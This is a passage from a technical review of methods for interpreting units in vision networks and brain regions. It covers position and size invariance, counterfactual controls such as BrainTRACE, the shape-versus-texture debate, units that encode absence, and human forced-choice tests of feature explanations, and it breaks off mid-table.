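Neri estimated how widely the observers were searching by taking the map from rows without a target and mathematically removing the blur due to the template. The estimated width grew roughly tenfold while the marked range grew 27-fold, so the observers adjusted to the markers, but not fully.

Neri also found that signal clamping can return something closer to the template's autocorrelation, a measure of how much the template resembles itself at each shift, because a signal of moderate strength also makes neighboring copies of the template more likely to give the largest response. An autocorrelation is always symmetrical, so an edge template, dark on the left and light on the right, could come back looking like a bar. Neri's human data also contradicted the model in which the largest response determines the decision. A model that first exaggerates bright regions and then adds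 up the evidence from every place fitted better, so a wide map doesn't show how an observer combines evidence from different places.

Another method aligns the noise with the location the observer chose. In *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, five people searched a region of 128 by 128 pixels for a faint blob and clicked where they thought it was. When they clicked on the wrong place, the experimenters centered the noise on the click before averaging. The resulting maps were generally clearer than maps from a fixed-location task, although they used only about 20% of the trials. The method recovered the weights of a simulated ideal observer fairly well, with some error for coarse patterns in white noise.

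These methods are often unnecessary when a researcher can read the network's activations. The researcher can record a channel at one position instead of taking the maximum over all positions. If the network uses max pooling, the researcher can also see which position supplied the maximum on each trial. Signal clamping is more useful for a deep unit whose inputs have already passed through several rounds of pooling, or for a model that returns only answers.

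### Position effects built into networks

Researchers often average a channel's responses over all positions to get one number per picture, which mixes the strength of a response with its extent. In a channel with 14 by 14 positions, a response of 10 at one position and zero elsewhere averages about 0.05, while a response of 0.1 everywhere averages 0.1. If the channel detects clock dials, a picture with a weak background texture could therefore rank above one with a perfect dial.

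Taking the maximum instead favors cluttered pictures, because they offer more chances for an accidental match. The largest of 196 independent Gaussian values is on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

Averaging over positions also makes reverse correlation misleading. If a channel applies the template (−1, 2, −1) all along a row of pixels, the three copies that overlap each middle pixel give it weights of −1, 2 and −1, which add up to zero. Only the two pixels at each end keep any weight, so someone reading the resulting map might wrongly conclude that the channel detects the borders of the picture.

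Some units do respond to borders. At the edge of a picture, part of the template falls outside the picture, and many networks fill the missing area with zeros, which is called *padding*. On a blank gray picture with a brightness of 0.5, the template (−1, 2, −1) gives zero in the middle, but 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 when centered on the first pixel. Later layers often pad their inputs too, so the effect can spread inward. Padding can also affect real examples. For the AlexNet unit that seemed to detect corners in the study by Pospisil and colleagues, one of the five photograph patches that activated it most extended beyond the edge of the picture.

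*Downsampling*, in which a network calculates responses only at every second or fourth position, has a subtler effect. Suppose a unit applies the template (−1, 2, −1) at even-numbered pixels only and outputs the largest response, or zero if all of them are negative. A light pixel on a black background gives 2 at position 4 but 0 at position 5. The unit would look very sensitive to position, but the cause is the sampling grid. Pospisil and colleagues plotted how the selectivity of fourth-layer units in AlexNet changed with position and found ripples eight pixels apart, the same as the spacing of units in the second layer. They would have missed the ripples if they had moved the stimulus in steps of eight pixels.

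The patches of a vision transformer form a coarser grid and are often 16 pixels wide. Moving a pattern by 16 pixels puts the same pixels into a neighboring patch, while moving it by eight may split it between two patches. Transformers also need *position embeddings* or a similar code for each patch's position, because otherwise they treat the patches as an unordered set. A learned direction that partly overlaps with this code can respond to a location regardless of what is there. If most photographs of clocks have the clock in the middle, the explanations "clock" and "middle of the picture" are confounded.

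The white-noise tests by Lin and colleagues suggest how large such effects can be. In DINOv3, nearly all of the variation between patches recurred with fresh noise, so it must have depended on position. An experimenter can separate the effects of position and the patch grid by showing the pattern in several patches, at the same set of alignments within each. Comparing patches at the same alignment shows the effect of position, and comparing alignments within the same patch shows the effect of the grid. Subtracting the response to a blank image at each position would remove any constant effect of position, but not an interaction between position and pattern.

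### Artiphysiology

Pospisil and colleagues made position central to their study of AlexNet. They call their approach "artiphysiology" because it treats a network's units much as a physiologist treats neurons. They used silhouettes of 51 shapes, at up to eight rotations each, from experiments on macaque V4, a visual area about halfway along the pathway that processes objects. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular kind of bend at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point on the left.

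That description refers to the object's own center, so it predicts that the neuron will favor the same shapes after the object moves. For a fair comparison, Pospisil and colleagues needed network units that both fit the outline model and kept their preferences across positions. They had outline tuning data from 109 V4 neurons and position data from another 39.

AlexNet has more than 1.5 million units, but most are copies of each other at different positions. Testing one copy of each left 22,096 units. About 13% of these didn't respond to any silhouette, and 7% responded to only one. The researchers excluded units whose responses were much more or much less sparse than those of V4 neurons. The largest shape was 32 pixels across, in an image 227 pixels wide. They moved the shapes sideways across 100 pixels in two-pixel steps, and measured invariance only where every shape fitted inside the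 unit's receptive field. The receptive fields of first-layer units were too small for this test.

A unit's average response can stay high while its preferences among shapes change. The second-layer unit that seemed to detect a sharp corner pointing to the upper left had 87% of its maximum overall response when the shapes were 13 pixels left of center, but its responses to the shapes there were almost uncorrelated with its responses at the center. This suggested that "a corner pointing to the upper left" was the wrong explanation, even before photographs showed that the unit responded to oriented lines.

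To summarize the effect of position in one number, Pospisil and colleagues defined *translation invariance* as

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ)·SD(pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the list of a unit's responses to all the shapes at position i, Cov is the covariance between two lists, SD is the standard deviation of a list, and both sums run over all pairs of different positions. TI is 1 if the responses at different positions are perfectly positively correlated across shapes, and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

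The formula gives less weight to positions where the responses vary little. Suppose a unit's responses to three shapes are (10, 5, 0) at the first position, (8, 4, 0) at the second and (0.3, 0, 0.3) at the third. The first two lists have a correlation of 1, and neither correlates with the third. The average pairwise correlation is only 0.33, but TI is 0.93, because the unit hardly responds at the third position, so its responses there vary little and get little weight.

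A high TI does not mean that the response stays the same. If the responses fell from (10, 5, 0) to (1, 0.5, 0), TI would still be 1. A high TI also doesn't identify which property the unit detects, since a unit that measures the total white area would get a perfect score.

In AlexNet, TI rose steadily with depth, but only the last four of the eight layers had a median TI that roughly matched or exceeded that of V4 neurons. Fit to the outline model improved much less with depth. The best unit, in the seventh layer, had a TI of 0.91 and a correlation of 0.77 with the outline model. The best scores from the two sets of V4 neurons were 0.97 for TI and 0.80 for correlation with the model. TI measured with vertical shifts had a correlation of 0.79 with TI measured with horizontal shifts.

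Most of the position invariance in AlexNet's last three layers depended on the learned weights, although reviewers of the study had objected that the invariance was unsurprising because convolutional networks are designed for it. Convolution ensures that when a pattern moves, a neighboring copy of the unit responds to it, but it doesn't ensure that the same unit keeps responding. Max pooling provides some tolerance, but an untrained AlexNet has the same convolution and pooling, and very few units in its last three layers reached the median TI of those layers in the trained network.

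A model can be too invariant to match the brain. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* criticizes HMAX, an older model of the visual system, because its shape units ignore where a shape lies within their receptive field, whereas V4 neurons are sensitive to it.

The study's scores also provide little evidence about copies near the border of the picture, because the central units in the convolutional layers have receptive fields at most 163 pixels wide, which don't reach that far. Pospisil and colleagues report that using larger shapes made little difference to their results, but they left measuring invariance to size for future work.

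### Size and spatial frequency

Measuring invariance to size is harder because enlarging a picture also lowers its spatial frequency. A patch of stripes with 4 cycles across 32 pixels has a spatial frequency of 4/32 = 0.125 cycles per pixel. Enlarging it to 64 pixels spreads the same 4 cycles over twice the distance, so the frequency falls to 0.0625. If the unit's response drops, the cause might be the larger patch or the wider stripes. To change the size without changing the frequency, the experimenter has to draw 8 cycles across 64 pixels.

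Crossing size with frequency separates their effects. This table shows the number of cycles in each stimulus:

| Patch width | 0.125 cycles per pixel | 0.0625 cycles per pixel | 0.03125 cycles per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 64 pixels | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 128 pixels | 16 | 8 | 4 |

A unit that responds only to stripe width has the same response to every stimulus in a column, and one that responds only to patch width has the same response to every stimulus in a row. Enlarging the original patch moves along the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, where every stimulus has 4 cycles. A unit that keeps responding along this diagonal but not elsewhere is tuned to the number of cycles, and is invariant to enlargement even though it is sensitive to both patch width and stripe width. The experimenter can't vary patch width while keeping both frequency and number of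 cycles fixed, because the number of cycles is frequency times patch width.

Doubling the width of a square patch also quadruples the number of striped pixels, so a unit that sums evidence over a region might respond more for that reason. Lowering the contrast would compensate but add another confound. A better approach is to measure each unit's response to contrast separately and check whether this response could explain the effect of size.

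The same problem affects other stimuli. Doubling the size of a drawn arc doubles its radius, length and line thickness. If the arc is 20 pixels from the center of the enlargement, it also moves to 40 pixels away. The experimenter can prevent this shift by enlarging the arc around its own center. Photographs are more difficult, because enlarging one spreads out the detail without adding finer detail, and at a fixed picture size it also cuts off some of the surroundings. The conclusion may also depend on the shape, as it did for most of the AlexNet units that Tripp tested.

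### When the tested range is too narrow

An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake and call a unit invariant after testing only small changes. Suppose a unit's response falls off around its preferred position as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. Moving the pattern 4 pixels from that position lowers the response by only 2%, so the unit looks invariant, but moving it 40 pixels lowers the response by 86%. A claim of invariance should state the range tested and, where possible, include changes large enough that the unit stops responding.

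The range of changes tested can also be too narrow. Most studies use shifts, rotations and changes of size because they are easy to program, but a unit might tolerate other changes much better. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) presents Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that searches for a unit's invariances instead of testing a preset list. It starts with a picture that strongly activates the unit. An image generator then produces new pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm selects those that differ as much as possible from the original while changing the unit's response as little as possible. The researcher can measure the difference between pictures in pixels or in the activations of an earlier layer.

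They tested the method mainly on the output units of ResNet50, an image classifier. Pictures selected to differ from the original in pixels mostly changed in brightness and contrast. Those selected to differ in a middle layer changed in texture, and those selected to differ in a late layer changed in pose. The search found pictures that differed more from the original in pixels than shifted, rotated or resized versions did, yet preserved the unit's response better. Testing only a preset list of changes would have given a misleading impression of which changes preserve these units' responses.

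However, some of these results are only loosely invariant. For 77 output units of a network trained to resist misleading pictures, responses to the supposedly invariant pictures were on average 34% lower than responses to the originals. The search is also limited to pictures the generator can produce, and the generator learned from natural-looking images. Failing to find an invariance is therefore weak evidence that the unit lacks it.

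Pixel distance is also a poor measure of meaningful change in a picture. Moving fine black and white stripes sideways by one stripe width reverses every pixel, although the pattern looks almost the same. Brightening the whole picture can also change every pixel a lot. Tausani and colleagues partly address this by measuring distance in the network's later layers, but those distances depend on what the network has learned to represent.

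The search is probably most useful for suggesting which properties to test. If it finds several views of a cup that activate the same unit, the experimenter can render one cup at many angles, with size, position and lighting fixed, and measure how far the cup can turn before the response falls.

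## Separating a feature from its surroundings

If an experimenter renders a cup at many angles but always on the same kitchen table, the results may hold only for cups on kitchen tables. This problem is worse in photographs. Clocks, for example, often hang in station halls, near signs and arched windows. Most dials are also pale with fine dark marks, so a unit that seems to detect clocks may be responding to their surroundings, or to a color or texture.

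Three control stimuli expose these confounds: the feature in varied surroundings, the surroundings without the feature, and related things that are not the feature. Suppose the photographs that most activate a unit show clocks in station halls. Three explanations predict different responses to the controls:

| Stimulus | Unit detects dials | Unit detects station halls | Unit detects round objects |
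|---|---|---|---|
| Clock in a station hall | high | high | high |
| Clock in a forest | high | low | high |
| Station hall without a clock | low | high | low |
| Dinner plate on a plain wall | low | low | high |

The experimenter needs all three controls. If a unit responds to either a dial or a station hall, it responds strongly to the clock in the forest, and only the empty hall shows that the hall also triggers it. If a unit responds only to the two together, it responds weakly to the forest clock and to the empty hall, which none of the three explanations predicts.

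Finding such photographs is slow, so researchers increasingly generate them or make *counterfactual edits*, which are copies of an input with one property changed and the rest preserved as far as possible.

### BrainTRACE

The most developed use of these controls comes from neuroscience. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman et al., 2026) presents BrainTRACE, a program that looks for regions of the human brain that respond to a given visual concept, such as hands, text or surfing. It works with fMRI, a brain scan that measures changes in blood oxygen related to neural activity. Scanning people is slow, so BrainTRACE relies mainly on an *encoder*, a network that predicts how strongly each of about 40,000 *voxels*, or small volumes of a person's brain, would respond to an image. The encoder was trained on scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs.

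For each concept, BrainTRACE prepares three sets of pictures:

- **Positive pictures:** a language model writes varied descriptions of the concept, and an image generator turns them into 200 pictures, plus 100 for the final evaluation.
- **Related pictures:** the language model proposes ten things that resemble the concept or often accompany it. For "person surfing" these might include "a man fishing", "beach" and "wave". The generator makes about ten pictures of each.
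- **Edited pictures:** for each of 50 positive pictures, the language model writes ten instructions for removing the concept with as little other change as possible, such as replacing a human face with an animal's. An image editor carries them out.

A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then discards any related or edited picture in which it still finds the concept.

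The encoder predicts every voxel's response to every picture, and BrainTRACE compares each voxel's responses to the positive pictures with its responses to the negatives that activate it most. The voxel's specificity is the mean of two scores. The first is the average response to the positive pictures minus the average response to the ten related pictures that activate the voxel most. The second is the average difference between the response to each positive picture and the highest response to any of its edits. Using the negatives that activate the voxel most matters because a voxel that responds to waves might respond weakly to most of the negatives for surfing, and averaging over all of them would make the voxel seem specific to surfing.

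Golbari and colleagues compared BrainTRACE with an earlier method, MindSimulator, on 260 concepts. MindSimulator picks the voxels with the highest predicted responses to photographs of a concept. In one person, 73.4% of its localizations failed, meaning that they had negative specificity on new pictures. Its region for surfing, for example, probably responds to water, people or body posture. BrainTRACE chose voxels by specificity instead, and reported no region for a concept if even the chosen voxels had negative specificity on the first set of pictures. This reduced failures to 23% and raised successes from 26.6% to 38.7%. These appear to be shares of all 260 concepts, in which case about 37% of the localizations that BrainTRACE reported still failed.

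The test is strict because it compares the concept with the ten hardest of about 100 related pictures. If the responses to all the related pictures follow a bell curve, the top ten average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a region whose response to the concept was 1.5 standard deviations above that mean would still get a negative score.

Golbari and colleagues conclude that most of the activation-based regions respond to correlated factors rather than the concept, but their other results suggest a weaker conclusion. For MindSimulator's 50 highest-scoring concepts, the average score was −0.44 against related pictures but +0.23 against edited pictures. Removing the concept lowered the predicted response, so the concept seems to matter, but related things activate these regions at least as strongly. A label such as "surfing" may therefore be too narrow rather than completely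 wrong.

Another limitation is that the edit scores depend entirely on the encoder, because nobody viewed the edited pictures in a scanner. If surfers nearly always appeared with waves in its training photographs, the encoder may wrongly predict a response to surfers in a region that actually responds to waves. Golbari and colleagues did run related checks on existing scans of people viewing photographs. In one test, 173 of 260 regions passed on generated pictures and 47 passed on real scans, compared with about 13 expected by chance. They attribute the gap largely to a shortage of suitable photographs, which is plausible but leaves many results unconfirmed. The method does recover well-known regions. For bodies and for words, 99% of its top 100 voxels lay in the expected areas, as did 90% for faces and 74% for places.

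### The same test on a network unit

With a network unit, the experimenter wouldn't need an encoder, because the network gives the exact response to every edited picture. A feature explanation also starts with a unit and proposes a concept, whereas BrainTRACE starts with a concept and looks for voxels. The photographs that activate the unit most strongly can therefore suggest distractors that a language model might miss. A language model asked about clocks would probably propose compasses and wristwatches, but not the pale stone of a station tower.

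In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoder features in a network that plans a car's path from a camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route. A feature that seems to detect red lights could instead respond to slow driving, so they kept the motion and route fixed and edited only the image. Turning a green light red strongly changed the activations of a few features and changed the planned path from driving on to stopping.

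Each of 9,000 images was also combined with three routes and two motion histories. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs explained another 18.5%. Route and motion explained the remaining two thirds. These shares depend on how much the chosen routes and histories differed, but they show that explaining these features from images alone could be misleading.

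### Cue conflict and the dispute over texture

An object's shape and texture are harder to separate than an object and its background, because a visible surface always has some texture. Experimenters can instead make a *cue-conflict* image, which combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made such images with a program that repaints one picture in the style of another, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. They had first tried silhouettes and line drawings. Networks did much worse than people on these, but possibly only because the pictures look so unlike photographs.

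Geirhos et al. (2019) showed 1,280 cue-conflict images to people and to four networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, chose it 31.2% of the time, so even the network with the well-studied curve detectors favored texture. When they trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose to 81%, so the preference isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

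Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the repainting spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the images contained more texture than shape. The texture also included color and pieces of shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them toward choosing by shape.

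Their more basic objection is that a forced choice measures which cue a network prefers, not which cue it relies on. Suppose a network answers with the category that has the most evidence, as long as that evidence is at least 2. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape contributes 3 to "cat" and the fur contributes 4. If elephant skin contributes 4 to "elephant", the network will call a cat with elephant skin an elephant every time, which looks like a complete texture bias. But if the experimenter removes the fur texture from the ordinary photograph, the shape still contributes 3, which is enough for the network to answer "cat".

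Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by suppressing one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, with a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and to remove color they converted the picture to gray. This table shows the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures:

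| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The result for local shape is good evidence that texture alone is not enough for the basic ResNet-50, because the shuffled pieces keep their texture. It is weaker evidence that shape matters more than texture, because the two cues were not suppressed equally. The smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, according to the researchers' own measures with nearly the same settings. Shuffling also adds straight edges between the pieces. A fairer comparison would suppress each cue in steps and compare accuracy at similar levels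 of suppression.

Suppressing one cue at a time can also miss redundant cues, just as covering one eye at a time does for a unit that responds to either eye. The invented cat network would fail only if the experimenter removed both fur texture and shape. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) allows for redundancy when testing whether a model's stated reasons match its answers. If a model says it recognized a car by its headlights, tires and windshield, it can give the same answer after an edit removes the headlights and still pass, provided it stops citing them. Burgert and colleagues also suppressed cues in pairs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and very low with only color.

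Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%. The usual test also ignores all but a few of the categories the network can choose from. When Kim and colleagues allowed every category, the average convolutional network identified the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%.

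An alternative to cue-conflict images is to make separate pictures of shapes and textures and record how highly the network ranks the correct category among all its categories. On this test, a standard ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the shape pictures show objects such as clocks and hourglasses, while the texture pictures show things such as strawberries and brain coral, so the balance may depend partly on the choice of categories.

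The evidence seems to support a narrower claim than either title. Standard networks trained on ImageNet often favor texture when it conflicts with shape, but they also need local shape to recognize ordinary photographs.

Because a unit's response is graded, the experimenter doesn't need the forced choice. To test a supposed clock detector, the experimenter can measure its response to a dial's shape with a neutral surface, to the dial's surface pattern without the shape, to both together, and to neither. From these four responses, the experimenter can calculate the effect of each cue and their interaction.

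### Units that respond to an absence

Some units respond less when a particular thing is present. Imagine a unit with the response

r = max(0, 3D − 4S)

where D is 1 if the picture contains a dial, S is 1 if it contains spokes, and each is otherwise 0. Such a unit could help a network tell clocks from wheels. A clock gives a response of 3, and removing the dial lowers it to 0. Every removal supports the explanation "this unit detects dials", because the clocks have no spokes to remove. Adding spokes to an empty wall has no effect either, because the response is already 0. The experimenter has to add spokes to a picture that activates the unit, which lowers the response from 3 to 0.

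In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron *encodes the absence* of a concept in a given picture if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. To look for this in image classifiers, they took the 100 images that most activated each unit in a late layer and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image. The patches came from the images that activated the unit least. In VGG19, a convolutional network, these patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94. Random patches lowered it only to 2.68, so covering a corner and adding edges explain little of the drop. In a vision transformer, the average fell from −0.14 to −0.24 with the low-activation patches and to −0.18 with random ones, so the evidence there is weaker.

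The same test shows that correlation isn't enough to establish suppression. An older method labels some units with logical expressions such as "NOT water" because they are rarely active where the concept appears in a set of labeled images. But adding patches of the supposedly excluded concept lowered VGG19's activations to 2.51, barely below the 2.53 with random patches.

Hesse and colleagues also found channels that responded to one dog breed and gave their lowest activations to similar breeds. One channel that was important for recognizing border collies had its lowest activations for Leonbergers. These examples are only illustrative, but they make sense, since ruling out similar breeds helps identify a dog's breed.

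Ignoring absences can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier of skin lesions on pictures in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a colored patch beside it. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. But the network still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy, and correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch beside them. Correcting for the absence as well reduced the bias but didn't remove it, raising this figure to 43%.

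*Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) warns against treating suppression as excitation in reverse. About half of the weights in a typical network are negative, but the usual activation function, ReLU, sets negative totals to zero. Suppression therefore affects the output only when something else would have activated the unit. The image that suppresses a unit most strongly may contain nothing that would have activated it. Near misses, such as wheels for a clock detector, seem more useful for learning what the suppression does.

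Neurons in the brain show suppression too. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, studied macaque area V4 with networks trained to predict individual neurons' responses. For each neuron, they searched 500,000 photographs for the ten with the highest predicted responses ("preferred") and the ten with the lowest ("anti-preferred"), then showed these to the monkey. A typical response to the preferred photographs exceeded 98.5% of the responses to random photographs, while a typical response to the anti-preferred ones exceeded only 5.5%. The anti-preferred photographs also pushed responses below the level for a blank gray screen, so they suppressed the neurons rather than simply lacking the preferred pattern.

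Most of the ResNet-50 units that Gondur and colleagues examined had an extreme only at the high end, partly because the researchers recorded them after ReLU, which removes the low end. Even for these units, a small network predicted responses better when trained on both the most and least activating images than when trained on the most activating images alone. When people guessed which of two images would activate a unit more, seeing the least activating images as well as the most activating ones helped them with models of V4 neurons but not with ResNet-50 units. So the least activating images contain useful information about a network unit, though people may struggle to put it into words.

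### How edits fail

Insertions and removals both leave artifacts. A pasted patch has edges, and an editing program that removes a clock has to fill in the wall behind it, perhaps with a smoother texture than the original. These artifacts might change a unit's response.

The best control is an edit of equal size that leaves the feature intact, such as using the same program to replace the clock with another clock. Suppose the response is 10 for the original picture, 4 without the clock, and 8 with the replacement clock. Editing then accounts for a drop of 2, and removing the clock accounts for the other 4. This assumes that both edits leave similar artifacts, so it helps to repeat the comparison with a second editing program. For a prompt, the experimenter can replace a different word of similar length and frequency as the control.

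Edits also change things the experimenter meant to keep. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes an edit that changed hair color, gender and makeup together. The method had moved the picture directly across a classifier's decision boundary, and the classifier relied on a cue correlated with all three.

Ding and colleagues check for unintended changes automatically. One program outlines the object that the edit should affect, and another aligns the original and edited pictures and marks the pixels that differ. An edit passes if it changes more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside. These limits are loose. If a clock covers 5% of a picture, an edit could pass even if it changed an area outside the outline more than five times the size of the clock. Pasting the edited region back into the original would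 keep the rest of the picture identical, but could leave a seam. The edit may still change several properties of the clock itself, so the experimenter needs more than one edit.

The automatic verifier can make mistakes too. Golbari and colleagues found that some of BrainTRACE's negatives for "sky", "reflection" and "lighting contrast" contained the concept. Scoring against the hardest negatives greatly magnifies the effect of such errors. If 10 of 100 related pictures for "sky" show the sky, a perfect sky detector will respond most to those ten, and its score against related pictures will be about zero. With an average over all 100 pictures, the same errors would shrink the difference by only a tenth. Correcting the errors takes little work, because a person needs to check only the ten hardest pictures for each concept and can replace any that are wrong.

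A verifier can also approve an edit that hasn't meaningfully removed the feature. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* points out that some visually meaningless patterns can fool several networks at once, so the network under test and the verifier may both react as if the object had changed. A second verifier with different training reduces this risk, but people should still inspect a random sample of the approved edits.

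## Scoring an explanation by its predictions for new stimuli

Even a perfect edit shows only how a unit responds to that edit. It doesn't show how much of the unit's behavior "this unit detects dials" accounts for. To find out, a researcher can give the explanation to someone who knows nothing else about the unit and ask for predictions about new pictures. The pictures have to be new because an explanation written to fit fifty photographs will probably fit those fifty even if it is wrong. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as

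P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The second term is easy to forget, and it is often well above the level of guessing.

### Why researchers use a forced choice

If participants see one picture at a time and say whether it strongly activates a unit, their scores depend partly on how readily they say "yes". Suppose the strength of a participant's impression is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 1 for strongly activating pictures and 0 for weakly activating ones, so that d′ = 1. If half the pictures are strongly activating, a participant who says "yes" to any impression above 0.5 is right 69% of the time. An equally sensitive but more cautious participant, who says "yes" only above 2, is right 57% of the time.

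In a *two-alternative forced choice*, the participant sees one strong and one weak picture together and picks the strong one. The participant compares two impressions, so they don't need to set a threshold. The difference between the impressions averages 1 with a standard deviation of √2, so both participants are right 76% of the time. Someone might still favor the picture on the left, but this habit alone can't raise the score above 50% if the strong picture appears equally often on each side.

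But participants in a forced-choice test can still use other clues in the pictures, and much of the research on these tests has been about finding such clues.

### Two occlusions of one photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues used a forced choice of this kind in their 2021 test, in which they covered part of each photograph with a patch. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit's response should be able to predict the effect of an intervention. They tried the patch at every possible position on each photograph, and participants chose between the copy that left the unit's activation highest and the copy that left it lowest. The units were channels of InceptionV1.

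The experiment had more than 12,000 trials, with 323 crowdsourced participants and two of the researchers. Each crowdsourced participant saw only one kind of reference:

- nine feature visualizations
- nine strongly activating photographs
- a mixture of the two
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch
- no references at all

Accuracy was 66% to 67% with each of the four kinds of reference, with no significant differences among them, and significantly lower, at 60%, without references. The two researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd, so careless participants don't explain the low scores.

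Participants who saw references scored 67%, which is 17 points above guessing, but comparison with the no-reference group shows that the references contributed only about 7 of those points. The researchers also scored some simple rules that ignore the references. One always chose the copy with the less central patch, and another chose the copy that hid less of the main object, as judged by three of the researchers. The main-object rule, which amounts to assuming that every unit detects the main object, scored 63%, about 4 points below people who had studied nine references. The center rule did worse, and participants' choices agreed with it less than with the other rules tested, so a preference for an uncovered center is unlikely to explain their accuracy.

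The average combines very different scores for different units. Participants scored clearly below 50% on one unit and very well on a few others, and they tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. The photographs also all came from the top of each unit's activation range, so the test shows little about whether people could predict a unit's ordinary responses.

### Larger networks and harder choices

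Two years later, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether making a network larger or training it on more data makes its units easier to understand. They studied nine networks, from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. This time participants saw references from both ends of a unit's activation range, then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those answers passed all the quality checks.

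People scored around 80% for all nine networks when given photographs as references. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Feature visualizations were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both.

But the new photographs were the most and least activating in the collection, which made the choice as easy as possible. For two networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualizations it was close to chance. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, so people who score 80% on the easy test may understand only a tiny part of the unit's range.

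Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that participants can also choose correctly without knowing what the unit detects. If the least activating references all show corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, a participant can simply reject that photograph. To measure how much this helps, the researchers replaced the most activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which should give little information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (1,840 trials).

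The ResNet-50 scored higher than the vision transformer in the earlier study, 83% to 80%, but the vision transformer was further above its own baseline, by about 27 points compared with 23 for the ResNet-50.

The control is convincing evidence that raw scores aren't comparable, but the corrected ranking is less certain. Subtracting a baseline assumes that people gain the same amount from the least activating images whether or not they also see the most activating ones. Gondur and colleagues found that adding the least activating images didn't help people with ResNet-50 units, which suggests that the two sets may contain much the same information. Rejecting corn can also reflect a real understanding of the unit, if the person knows that corn suppresses it.

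### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues then replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong picture. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. Two of these (ViT-S and ViT-B) had learned from labeled pictures, and the other four were *foundation models*, general-purpose networks that other systems build on. For each feature, participants saw a feature visualization, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where in the photographs it responded. The researchers made the heatmaps by hiding random parts of each photograph, much as in the Bubbles method.

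In the *localizability* task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the *semanticity* task, they described the feature in a sentence. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people. For each network, the researchers chose features that mattered for classifying the same 559 photographs, which gave between 545 and 1,305 features.

To score a click, the researchers found the percentile p of the heatmap value at that point and the percentile m of the heatmap's average value. A click at the average scores 0.5, and the score rises linearly with p to 1 at the highest value and falls linearly to 0 at the lowest. If m is 70% and p is 85%, the click is halfway from the average to the top and scores 0.75. The researchers call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks on this heatmap would average 0.40, because 70% of the pixels lie below the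 average. The expected score from random clicks therefore still varies between features, and it is usually lower for more concentrated heatmaps because they usually have a higher m.

| Network | Training | Median localizability (%) | Match between description and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labeled pictures | 80.3 | 0.274 |
| ViT-B | labeled pictures | 86.0 | 0.273 |
| DINOv2 | foundation model | 71.0 | 0.259 |
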